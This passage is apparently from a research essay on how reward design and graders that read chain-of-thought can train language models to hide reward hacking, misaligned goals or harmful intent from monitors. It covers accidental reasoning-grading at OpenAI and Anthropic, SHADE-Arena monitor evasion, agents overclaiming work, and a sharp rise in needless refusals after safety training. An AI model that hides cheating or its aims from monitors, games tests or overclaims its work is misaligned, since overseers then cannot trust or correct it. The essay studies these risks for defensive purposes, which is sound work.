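*Apriel-Reasoner* also reduces the penalty on hard problems, which it identifies by how rarely the model solves them. If the model starts to hard-code solutions to a hard problem, the recorded success rate rises, so the problem counts as easy and the full penalty returns. A similar difficulty affects penalties that apply only to correct answers, which *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines as a way to keep training stable. A hard-coded program that passes the tests counts as correct, so the penalty applies to every word of its explanation but not to an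 honest attempt that fails.

A length penalty is the same for every token, so it doesn't single out admissions. But the model loses least by cutting remarks it makes only out of habit. More selective penalties could make this worse. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shifts the penalty towards the steps that matter least. With this method, a small model's reasoning averaged 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 under a uniform penalty, at the same accuracy. If a remark about the tests counts as unimportant, its δ is larger than under a uniform penalty. If the remark is what leads the model to the hard-coded program, it may count as important and avoid the penalty.

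The larger problem is how much reasoning disappears. A penalty on whole responses cut the small model's reasoning by over 56% on average. In the narrative study, a length penalty cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response from about 115 tokens to 17 on a task about plot holes in stories, while its accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. Seventeen tokens leave little room for any reasoning, including an admission of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to object to the shorter responses.

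OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor suggests that shortening it makes monitoring harder. This may not always happen, as the title of *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* states. A low δ therefore does not show that a length penalty is safe, and the developer has to test monitorability separately.

### Is a small pressure harmless?

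When passing the tests is worth 1, a δ of 0.02 hardly matters in some groups of attempts. If half the attempts in a group pass and half fail, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5. The training program divides by this, so a δ of 0.02 becomes a difference in advantage of 0.04 between silent and stated shortcuts, which random variation will mostly obscure.

When every attempt in a group passes, though, the same division turns even a slight preference into a full-sized training signal, as it did with the clarity judge in the earlier example. Such groups are common once a shortcut works reliably. The pressure therefore goes from weak to strong as cheating becomes widespread, which is when the developer most needs to see it in the reasoning. Not dividing by the standard deviation avoids this amplification and seems to be an easy precaution for anyone who grades reasoning.

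The penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model is another protection. If training ran until nothing changed, this penalty would limit how far a preference could go. For a drift penalty of weight β, a standard result gives

odds of silence after training = odds before × e^(δ/β)

The "odds of silence" are the probability of a silent shortcut divided by that of the same shortcut with a mention, and the formula uses raw rewards. With δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, which is hardly worth worrying about. With β = 0.001, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Real training stops long before the odds rise that far, so the formula gives a limit rather than a forecast. Still, it shows that whether a δ is small depends on how strongly the rest of the training keeps the model from changing.

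A developer might instead try to design a grader with no unwanted preference at all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when it is safe to train on a stand-in for what the developer really wants. They call the stand-in and the true reward a hackable pair if there are two ways of behaving that they rank in opposite orders. They prove that if every random mixture of behaviours is possible, the only safe pairs are those that rank all behaviour the same way and those in which one reward gives everything the same score.

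An output-only grader belongs to the second kind when the output is fixed, because it gives all reasoning the same score. A rubric for the reasoning that leaves out candour belongs to neither kind if the developer cares about candour. The proof shows that a bad trade exists, but not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative.

In another example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is safe, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is not, because the robot would then choose the attic over the other two rooms combined. In this setting, a reward can safely leave things out if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it keeps. Most rubrics that leave out candour about cheating probably fail that test, since a developer who relies on monitoring would value candour above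 another tidy algebra step.

### Paying for candour

A developer could deliberately try to make δ negative by adding a criterion that rewards a model for admitting a shortcut. The simplest version would also reward false confessions. In the worked example with tests that miss the shortcut, the rubric could give 1 to any reasoning that admits a shortcut and 0 to the rest. The stated shortcut would then earn 1.0 and the silent one 0.7, so δ would be −0.3. But an honest attempt would earn 0.21 on average if its reasoning is accurate and 0.51 if it falsely confesses, so the model would learn to confess on every attempt. A monitor that relied on these confessions would flag every attempt and have a g-mean² score of zero.

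The criterion therefore has to reward a true account, so the grader must know what happened. For example, the oracle reward that Anwar and colleagues used as a reference point is +1 if a monitor reading the reasoning reaches the correct verdict and −1 if it doesn't. A silent shortcut and a false confession both mislead the monitor, so both score −1. This reward requires someone to supply the correct verdict for every attempt.

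Their mutual information reward needs no verdicts. It compares how likely an output is given the attempt's own reasoning with how likely it is given the other attempts' reasoning. A false confession should lower the reward, because it makes an honest program less predictable from the reasoning. But if every attempt in the group writes the same hard-coded program, and that program is equally likely whatever the reasoning, the reward is zero for all of them, including any that admit the cheating.

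Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a model would exploit this reward if told about it. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions and, in one version, told it that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of attempts that repeated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But a judge found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of attempts, and the estimated mutual information increased only modestly. This is fairly reassuring about this model, though the questions gave it no shortcut to conceal.

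Rewarding true accounts does not by itself discourage cheating. With a perfect grader, a shortcut that the model admits to earns 1.0 and an honest attempt that it describes accurately earns 0.51, so the model learns to cheat openly. A developer who wants to find and repair loopholes might accept that for a while. To discourage the cheating, the developer has to penalise it, and the details of the penalty can reverse the sign of δ.

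Suppose the logs of the model's actions reveal 80% of shortcuts. A shortcut that the grader knows about loses its whole reward of 1, and admitting it earns back 0.1. If the grader treats an admission as proof, a silent shortcut earns 0.2 on average, because the logs miss it one time in five, and an admitted one earns 0.1. The model therefore learns silence even though the rubric offers a bonus for candour. Now suppose the grader applies the penalty only on the evidence of the logs, and gives the bonus only when the logs confirm the admission. The silent shortcut still earns 0.2, but the admitted one earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. An honest attempt earns 0.30, more than either shortcut. These margins are thin and depend on how many shortcuts the logs reveal, but the general rule is that an admission should never be the evidence for the penalty.

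Researchers have built most of the parts for such a grader, largely for evaluation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) audits agents that have to review a set of files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, and a judge compares this record with the agent's final reply and report. An agent that skipped some files counts as overclaiming only if it explicitly claims to have read files in full, never touched at least one of those files, and disclosed nothing that would excuse the gap. Agents may read selectively if they are open about it. A false confession would gain an agent nothing, because whether it touched every file is determined by the record alone. The judge never receives the agent's transcript, so developers could reward this form of candour without any grader reading the reasoning.

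Ferreira and colleagues ran the model a second time with the cue removed from the prompt to see whether its answer changed. If it did, they added a sentence to the original response admitting the use of the cue, even if the response already contained one, before giving it to the reward model. The model could no longer avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission. On the pronoun task, this reduced unfaithful explanations from 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3% with the larger reward model. On the algebra problems, it helped only in the version that also checked whether the original answer was correct, where the share fell from 27.2% to 23.6%. The method requires knowing which cue to remove, so developers can't use it against a loophole they don't know about.

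*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to report hidden objectives, again with the advantage that the truth is known in advance. Its judge receives the real objective, a decoy and the transcript of an interrogation, and scores how much the model revealed. These scores have a correlation of 0.976 with a separate count of the details disclosed, which suggests that a judge can recognise a true confession when it has the real objective to compare it with.

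Without that comparison, judges may be biased towards finding guilt. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave language models a verified record and asked whether a source of reward information was honest. The models caught dishonest sources but also judged some honest ones dishonest. The study covers three models and 64 simulated cases. The models had to answer in a single token, so a judge that could reason first might do better.

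Such errors would matter most for a candour reward if they were concentrated in particular kinds of solution. Suppose a judge wrongly accuses an honest attempt with probability f and awards the point to whichever account matches its verdict. An accurate account then earns the point with probability 1 − f, and a false confession earns it with probability f. At an overall error rate of 20%, the model clearly earns more by reporting accurately. But a very short, correct program can look a lot like a hard-coded one, and if the judge wrongly accuses more than half of these short programs, the model will learn to confess falsely whenever its honest solution is short.

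## Safety judges that score the reasoning

A safety judge checks for harm, so it is the closest thing in ordinary training to an explicit misbehaviour monitor. If the judge reads the model's reasoning, the model can lose reward for something it wrote there but never acted on.

### Two graders in one training run

In the training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the safety reward model read the reasoning but the helpfulness reward model did not. The helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and learned which answer in each pair was better. The safety model trained on 106,000 prompts, each with one response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and it scored each response on its own.

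A label like this covers the whole text, including the reasoning. Suppose a model considers helping with a scam, decides against it and politely refuses. The reward model will give higher scores to refusals with no sign of that deliberation if the labellers marked such responses unsafe because of the reasoning, but not if they marked them safe.

DeepSeek limited the safety model's effect on R1's reasoning. The safety model scored only attempts at a set of 12,000 safety questions, and DeepSeek used both reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking. To avoid reward hacking, it also used no trained reward model on mathematics, programming or logic problems, so the safety model never scored R1's reasoning on those.

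The published results don't show the separate effect of the safety grader, because the last stage combined several rewards. During that stage, scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 78.1 to 79.8 on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek rates the finished model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its safety report covers public benchmarks, in-house tests, several languages and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but not monitorability.

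### A rubric for safe thinking

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade the reasoning more directly in *SAVeR²*. Their judge, GPT-4o, receives a harmful request, a summary of its risks and the model's reasoning. It awards 0.5 if the reasoning identifies and analyses every key risk, and another 0.5 if the reasoning contains nothing harmful, unethical or illegal. Under the second criterion, the model must not even speculate about specific materials or steps that someone could use to do harm, and the judge must choose the lower score when in doubt.

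This is one of four rewards, each worth up to 1 point:

| Reward | What the judge reads | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning | The request and the reasoning | Naming the risks without harmful content |
| Non-maliciousness | The request and the answer | A safe refusal that still offers some help |
| Consistency | The reasoning and the answer | An answer that follows from the reasoning |
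| Usefulness | The request and the answer | Safe, constructive advice |

Sun and colleagues describe the non-maliciousness reward as covering the reasoning too, but the prompt they print gives the judge only the answer.

The consistency reward matters for monitorability because it can work against the pressure to hide bad intent. Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and three attempts all write it. They get nothing for non-maliciousness or usefulness, so only the other two rewards can separate them. A literal reading of the printed prompts gives roughly these scores:

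| Reasoning before the harmful email | Safety reasoning | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fraud and decides to help anyway | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Treats the request as an ordinary email | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Names the fraud and decides to refuse | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the safety-reasoning reward alone, the highest-scoring way to misbehave is to write a refusal in the reasoning and then help anyway. The consistency reward removes that advantage because the answer contradicts the reasoning. But playing innocent still scores 0.3 more than admitting the fraud. The consistency prompt gives 0.3 for refusing a recognised risk or answering a request judged safe, and openly deciding to help a fraudster meets neither condition. In the previous section's terms, δ is positive for playing innocent and negative for the false refusal.

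A proper refusal can earn up to 4 points, so the model should mostly learn to refuse. When it does write the email, anyone can see the harm in the output without reading the reasoning. The greater danger is that the model learns to write innocent-looking reasoning here and then does the same on tasks where the output also looks clean, such as a program with a hidden flaw.

Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this by comparing the trained model's probabilities for each token with the original model's. On safety prompts, the difference was large and lasted through the whole response, while on general prompts it stayed small. The small difference on general prompts is mildly reassuring about other tasks, but a model could stop writing an occasional remark about cheating without much effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

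### What the grading achieved

The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. The first two score columns come from the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark, which rates the answer and the reasoning separately. The comparison method was ordinary reinforcement learning with a single verdict on whether the response was safe.

| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning | Average of all safety tests | General ability |
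|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 24.6 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Single safety verdict | 98.8 | 27.3 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 98.9 | 77.9 | 92.8 | 64.8 |

Training with the single verdict made almost every answer safe but hardly changed the reasoning score, which supports the designers' claim that safe answers don't guarantee safe reasoning. The gain from SAVeR² is less surprising, because the benchmark checks the reasoning for awareness of risk and the rubric rewards the model for writing about risk.

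Grading the reasoning also seems to have made the answers safer. When Sun and colleagues removed the safety-reasoning reward and kept the others, the share of safe responses fell from 99.6% to 93.7% on one set of harmful requests and from 98.4% to 89.6% on a set of jailbreaks. A developer who hides the reasoning from the grader could lose some of this benefit.

The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, raising its score for safe reasoning from 38.0 to 73.0, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The main side effect, measured on the 7-billion-parameter model, was needless refusal. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked risky, and SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered it to 22.3%.

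Sun and colleagues kept general ability fairly stable by training on ordinary problems at the same time and removing conflicts between the two updates. Let g_s be the direction of the safety update and g_r the direction of the update for ordinary problems. If the two partly oppose each other, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the program replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

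For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the inner product is −2. The correction removes the −1, which would have undone progress on ordinary problems, and leaves a safety update of (3, 0). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 with this step and 90.6 without it. The correction protects only what the ordinary rewards measure, which is mostly right answers. It would protect monitorability only if the developer also had a training objective for it.

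### A penalty for saying nothing

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents, models that act through tools such as email or a file system. Its rubric covers the choice of tools, the inputs the agent gives them, the final response and helpfulness. Ordinary programs check nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. A judge model decides only whether the final response is a refusal.

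None of these checks depends on the content of the reasoning. Even so, Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward if the reasoning in the agent's final turn is empty. They explain that the model may otherwise omit its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints. They present this as a risk rather than a measured effect.

An agent can have an incentive to skip its reasoning even when no grader reads it. Under the rubric, the agent should refuse most harmful requests without using a tool, and a refusal takes little thought. Each turn is also limited to 1,024 tokens, and skipping the reasoning makes the agent less likely to run out before finishing, which scores −0.5.

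A judge that reads the reasoning can strengthen the incentive to leave it empty, because empty reasoning contains nothing harmful. Under Sun and colleagues' rubric, empty reasoning would still earn the 0.5 for harmlessness. It would lose the 0.5 for naming the risks, so that criterion discourages empty reasoning much as Loye and colleagues' penalty does.

The penalty for omitting reasoning has limits, though. The rubric score ranges from −1 to 1, and an attempt that meets every criterion without reasoning still scores 0.4, the same as a reasoned attempt that meets 70% of the criteria by weight. The model can also avoid the penalty by writing anything, even the "Output code" to which Yan and Hewitt's models sometimes reduced their reasoning, which would give a monitor almost no information.

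Loye and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can make agents much safer without grading the content of their reasoning. The researchers compared RUBAS with a reward from a guard model, which is a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text. The guard model gave one verdict on the request and the final response together. Risk is the average over four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. Tool use measures how well the model calls functions.

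| Model | Risk before training | Risk with guard model | Risk with RUBAS | Tool use before | Tool use with RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 26.0 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | Training failed | 28.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

RUBAS did better than the guard model because it gave more detailed feedback about actions. Such feedback is an alternative to reading the agents' reasoning, at least for harm that shows up in a tool call. Loye and colleagues didn't measure how harmful that reasoning was, so the table doesn't resolve the problem that worried Sun and colleagues.

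### What other recipes read

Several other methods grade the reasoning for safety. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a judge model score both the reasoning and the final answer. It reports that models distinguish safe from unsafe content better in their answers than in their reasoning, and argues that rewarding only safe answers may do little to close that gap.

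*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning set-up in which a guard model scores the response. The reward is

p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

where each p is the guard model's probability for that verdict. If it gives 0.6 to "safe" and 0.2 to "unsafe", the reward is 0.75. The paper describes this as confidence in the safety of the generated trace, which suggests that the guard model reads the reasoning. A second reward requires the markers that enclose the reasoning. Like the RUBAS penalty, it checks for form and not for content.

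*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) rewards a model when its internal representations move towards a region associated with safety as it reasons. It also rewards a safe final text and agreement between the representations and that text. No judge has to penalise particular sentences, so this might put less direct pressure on the wording. But it could undermine the probes that developers might use when the written reasoning stops being informative, because probes read the same kind of internal signal that this method trains.

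| Recipe | What the safety reward depends on |
|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | The reasoning and the summary, with one score for both |
| Sun and colleagues | The reasoning, the answer and their consistency |
| Loye and colleagues | Tool calls, their inputs, the final response and whether the reasoning is empty |
| *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* | The reasoning and the answer |
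| *ThinkSafe* | The response, apparently with its reasoning, and its format |
| *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* | Internal representations of the reasoning, the final text and their consistency |

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Loye and colleagues report testing monitorability after training. Their safety scores can't replace such a test, because reasoning free of harmful content scores well whether the model has become harmless or has only learned to leave that content out.

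### Harmful content in visible reasoning

Designers have safety judges score the reasoning because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a model can set out harmful details there before refusing the request in its final answer. A user who can read the reasoning still gets those details.

A developer who runs the model on its own servers can solve this without grading the reasoning, by hiding it or by showing users a summary written by a second model. If the second model has its own weights, the developer can penalise it for harmful summaries without changing the model that does the reasoning. But either way, users and outside researchers can no longer check the original reasoning.

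The developer can also filter responses after the model has written them. DeepSeek's service checks each query against a list of risky keywords and uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to review responses against 11 written safety standards. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this raises safety from moderate to superior. A filter can block a response without affecting the reward, so the model doesn't learn from being blocked.

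Neither solution works once a developer publishes the model's weights, as DeepSeek did. People who run the model on their own computers can read everything it writes and leave out the filter. Training is then the main protection the developer can offer, and DeepSeek acknowledges that further training by others could compromise that protection too. The case for grading the reasoning is therefore much stronger for open models than for models only the developer runs.

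### Harmful information and stated intent

Safety judges can penalise reasoning for containing harmful information, such as working instructions for a weapon, or for stating bad intent, such as a plan to leave a flaw in a program because the user won't notice it. A monitor needs to find the plan, but it can usually do without the instructions. A judge that penalised only harmful information would therefore damage monitorability much less than one that also penalised stated intent.

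The published rubrics don't make this distinction. Sun and colleagues' rubric can deduct the same 0.5 for weapon instructions as for an unethical plan. Another prompt in their paper deducts 0.5 if the reasoning adopts a harmful stance or persona that the request suggests. A monitor should flag a model that has adopted such a stance, but the penalty encourages the model not to show it. DeepSeek's labels also distinguish only between safe and unsafe.

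The rubric gives the model points for recognising what a malicious user wants. But a model could become very good at describing other people's bad intentions while learning to leave out its own.

Reasoning that ends in a safe decision can still be useful to a monitor, because it shows which harmful options the model considered. Safety training may reduce this kind of deliberation. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning lowered a model's uncertainty at points where unsafe reasoning could branch, so the model explored fewer harmful paths. This improves safety only if the model has stopped considering those options, rather than just leaving them out of the text.

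A judge could probably distinguish information from intent in simple cases. Sun and colleagues already have a language model list the harmful content relevant to each request, for use in the non-maliciousness reward. A judge that penalised reasoning only for matching items on such a list should not penalise a bare statement of intent.

The developer could check this with the deletion test from the previous section. Deleting the harmful details should raise the score, and deleting only the stated intent should leave it unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 90% of its scores for reasoning, but that agreement doesn't show that the judge would pass this test. The annotators may also mark reasoning down for stating bad intent, in which case both they and the judge would give higher scores to reasoning that leaves the intent out.

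Plans are harder to judge because one sentence can contain both harmful information and the agent's intent. If an agent writes that it will describe a data-stealing program as a backup tool so that a reviewer approves it, the sentence describes a harmful technique and is also evidence that the agent means to use it. A judge that penalises the agent for writing the technique therefore also penalises it for revealing its intent.

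Even a judge that scored every piece of reasoning correctly might teach a broader habit than its developer intended. The model learns from the judge's scores, not its explanations, so it could learn to avoid any mention of wrongdoing. To test for this, a researcher could take Sun and colleagues' fully trained model and the version trained without the safety-reasoning reward, give both the same programming tasks with a loophole, and compare how often a monitor catches each one cheating.

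## The accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained frontier models with graders that received the reasoning by mistake. These accidents are the closest thing to a real-world test of ordinary graders, and they happened in much larger training runs than most published experiments. Any effect is hard to isolate, though, because in most cases the developer had no unaffected copy of the same model for comparison.

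### How the graders got the reasoning

Anthropic (2025) stated in a December 2025 addition to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The code that calculates the reward could read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

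Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also received the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, technical errors later exposed the reasoning again, in "a small fraction of episodes", while the company was training Mythos 5.

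The 8% error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of them contained reasoning, the chance of seeing no reasoning in 100 examples is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have needed to know that reasoning wasn't supposed to be there, and Redwood suspects that nobody had the job of checking this across all the teams building training tasks. The earlier Opus 4.6 error was much harder to find because, at a rate of 0.01%, it would appear in a sample of 100 only about 1% of the time.

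A better check for rare errors is to automatically alter the reasoning in many attempts, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. This is similar to the deletion test for the pressure to omit, but it looks for any influence of the reasoning on the score.

OpenAI found its own errors by running an automatic system over past training runs to detect when graders received reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model released in March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research, in its earlier post about Anthropic, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Redwood later reviewed a draft of OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI revised the draft in response to Redwood's main criticisms.

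### Did Anthropic's graders react to what they read?

A grader that sees a model's reasoning puts pressure on that reasoning only if it affects the score. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argued that showing the grader the reasoning would not have mattered on these tasks, because office work is judged by whether the model completed the task and the grader would have no reason to score the reasoning.

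Another commenter replied that developers often include some of their general conduct rules in a judge's rubric, and that those rules would penalise a stated intent to misbehave. Even a judge checking only for completion might mark down an attempt whose reasoning stated a plan to cheat.

The two commenters may be thinking of different graders. A program that compares a number in a spreadsheet with the right answer ignores any reasoning it receives, so its δ is zero. A general preference model can have a positive δ, as Ferreira and colleagues found when the prompt forbade a shortcut. Anthropic says preference models received the reasoning "in some cases". The share of attempts in which the reasoning affected the reward was therefore probably below 8%, but it's impossible to say how far below.

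Anthropic also doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

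Attributing this rise to the grading would be a mistake. Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training, yet it was one of the earlier models that almost never succeeded. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, whose training also exposed some reasoning, did worse on SHADE-Arena than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could by itself explain the rise.

Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model still solved them. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. But a model that leaves out an incriminating remark would pass the same test.

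Outside evidence is equally hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the case for the safety of Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It observed that the model often rationalised incomplete work in its reasoning, for example by calling a result "directionally correct", and considered this some indication that the model tends to obscure what is happening from a monitor. The habit could have come from many parts of training, and nobody can tell how much the graders contributed without a copy of Opus 4.6 whose reasoning was never graded.

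### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI had more evidence about its own models and concluded that the grading probably did not substantially affect their monitorability. Redwood assessed two lines of evidence and mostly agrees.

OpenAI first compared the scores that the affected graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two graders that had slightly different prompts and couldn't read the reasoning. This rules out a large, common effect, such as a grader lowering the score of one attempt in four because of something in the reasoning.

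The comparison doesn't rule out a rare effect. Suppose that the two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts, which Redwood considers plausible. That is 30 disagreements in 1,000 attempts. If access to the reasoning changed the score of one more attempt, the total would be 31, and nobody would notice the difference. But if that was the only attempt in which the model admitted a dangerous goal, the grader would have penalised every such admission in the sample.

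A more sensitive check would be to run the deletion test on the affected grader with a few hundred attempts that mention misconduct, because most attempts in a random sample involve no misconduct.

As a second check, OpenAI ran its monitorability tests during the affected stages of training, and the score stayed about constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found that the score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rerun is stronger evidence than a constant score, because monitorability might have risen during those stages without the graders.

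This check rules out broad damage of the kind the tests measure, but it would miss the loss of a particular kind of remark that the tests never elicit. For example, a model could stop mentioning a wish for power and still openly say that it used a hint from the prompt.

The published scores for the finished model show a similar result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model's overall monitorability is somewhat below that of GPT-5 Thinking and slightly above that of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The model also had little ability to control its reasoning, following instructions about its form or wording in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

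There were two substantial declines relative to GPT-5 Thinking, one of them on a test of scheming, the subject closest to Redwood's worry. After reading samples, OpenAI attributed much of this decline to the test. The monitor often flagged behaviour as suspicious when the answer grader didn't count it as the relevant kind of failure, and there were few true cases of scheming to detect. This explanation is reasonable, and the two models differ in too many ways to blame the decline on the affected grader. But it also means the test most relevant to hidden aims wasn't working well enough to be reassuring.

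### How a rare penalty could matter

Redwood describes a scenario consistent with both checks. Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts scored by the affected grader, the model's reasoning mentions that it has misaligned goals and wants power. The grader scores these attempts lower because of the mention and treats all the others normally. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning its goals. Nothing else in its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same.

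The affected share of all attempts would then be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The larger figure would be right if the mention appeared in 1% of the affected grader's attempts, a rate that the review uses in a footnote.

Even a tiny share of affected attempts could amount to a lot of training at a frontier company. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so Redwood uses an illustrative total of ten trillion tokens. The affected attempts would contain 1.5 billion tokens at a share of 1.5 in 10,000, or 150 million at 1.5 in 100,000. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens (a figure invented for this example), that is 150,000 or 15,000 attempts, respectively.

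Redwood argues that its figure could plausibly exceed all the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The corrected figure makes that less likely but doesn't settle the question, because the true total is unknown. GPT-5.4 Thinking also started from a more capable base model than those experiments used, so it might need fewer examples to learn the same habit.

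The other 98.5% of attempts may not have prevented the model from learning to hide misaligned goals. If their graders never received the reasoning, mentioning such a goal didn't affect the reward, so those attempts didn't directly reinforce the habit of mentioning it. However, as training makes these remarks rarer, the remaining ones become harder to remove, because the grader has fewer chances to penalise them.

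OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have had good ones. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in one attempt in 1,000, people reading the transcripts, or models searching them for anomalies, would have had many chances to notice. They would be less likely to notice if milder signs disappeared, such as occasional remarks that only hint at such goals.

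### Adding up a weak preference

A grader could also put weak pressure on the reasoning across many attempts. Redwood gives the example of a grader whose score changes because of the reasoning only 1% of the time, and then by one point out of ten. To judge whether this is dangerous, a developer needs some way to compare a large amount of weak pressure with a small amount of strong pressure.

Redwood assumes that the effect scales linearly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the part of the reward caused by the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reward. Training on N attempts then changes the reasoning about as much as training on

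ε × N

attempts in which the reasoning determines the entire reward. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and there are 10 million attempts, the weak preference is worth about 1,000 attempts of full-strength pressure. (The reasoning's share of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, would be only 1 in 100 million.)

The assumption follows from the simplest version of the training update. If the reward is a + b, where b is the part caused by the reasoning, the update is proportional to

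(a + b) × ∇ log P = a × ∇ log P + b × ∇ log P

so making b ten times smaller also makes its contribution ten times smaller. If each update changes the model only slightly, the contributions roughly add up over many attempts. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but nobody has shown that it holds in frontier training, and Redwood expects that the teams who do such training know much more about it than outsiders.

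A linear estimate may be too low, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify a slight preference, or too high, because the drift penalty can limit how far that preference grows. Which error is larger depends on details of the training recipe.

OpenAI also tested the effect of pressure on the reasoning more directly, in several reinforcement learning experiments. Various amounts of training did not noticeably change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

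Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, but training may change different properties at different speeds. Expressions of confidence are common, so the grader can compare them in every group of attempts. An admission of a misaligned goal may appear once in 1,000 attempts, and a model might be able to drop it without doing any worse at the task. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like this. Until someone does, the number of affected samples is an imperfect guide to how much damage they could do.

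### Evidence of bad aims and detection of bad acts

Redwood concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The 80% is a share of that extra worry, not the probability that the models are safe. For example, if someone raised their estimate of the risk of deploying a model from 1% to 2% on learning that graders had read its reasoning, removing 80% of the increase would bring the estimate down to 1.2%.

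The reviewer separately and more roughly estimates a chance of about 3%, which he marks with a question mark, that the grading led the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. He thinks such suppression would be bad news even if the models' reasoning remains useful for catching dangerous behaviour.

A developer reads a model's reasoning for two purposes. One is to learn whether the model has bad aims. If the reasoning during an ordinary task includes a wish to avoid human control, the developer can investigate before the model does any harm. The other is to catch the model in a harmful act, such as copying its own weights to an outside computer, in time to stop it.

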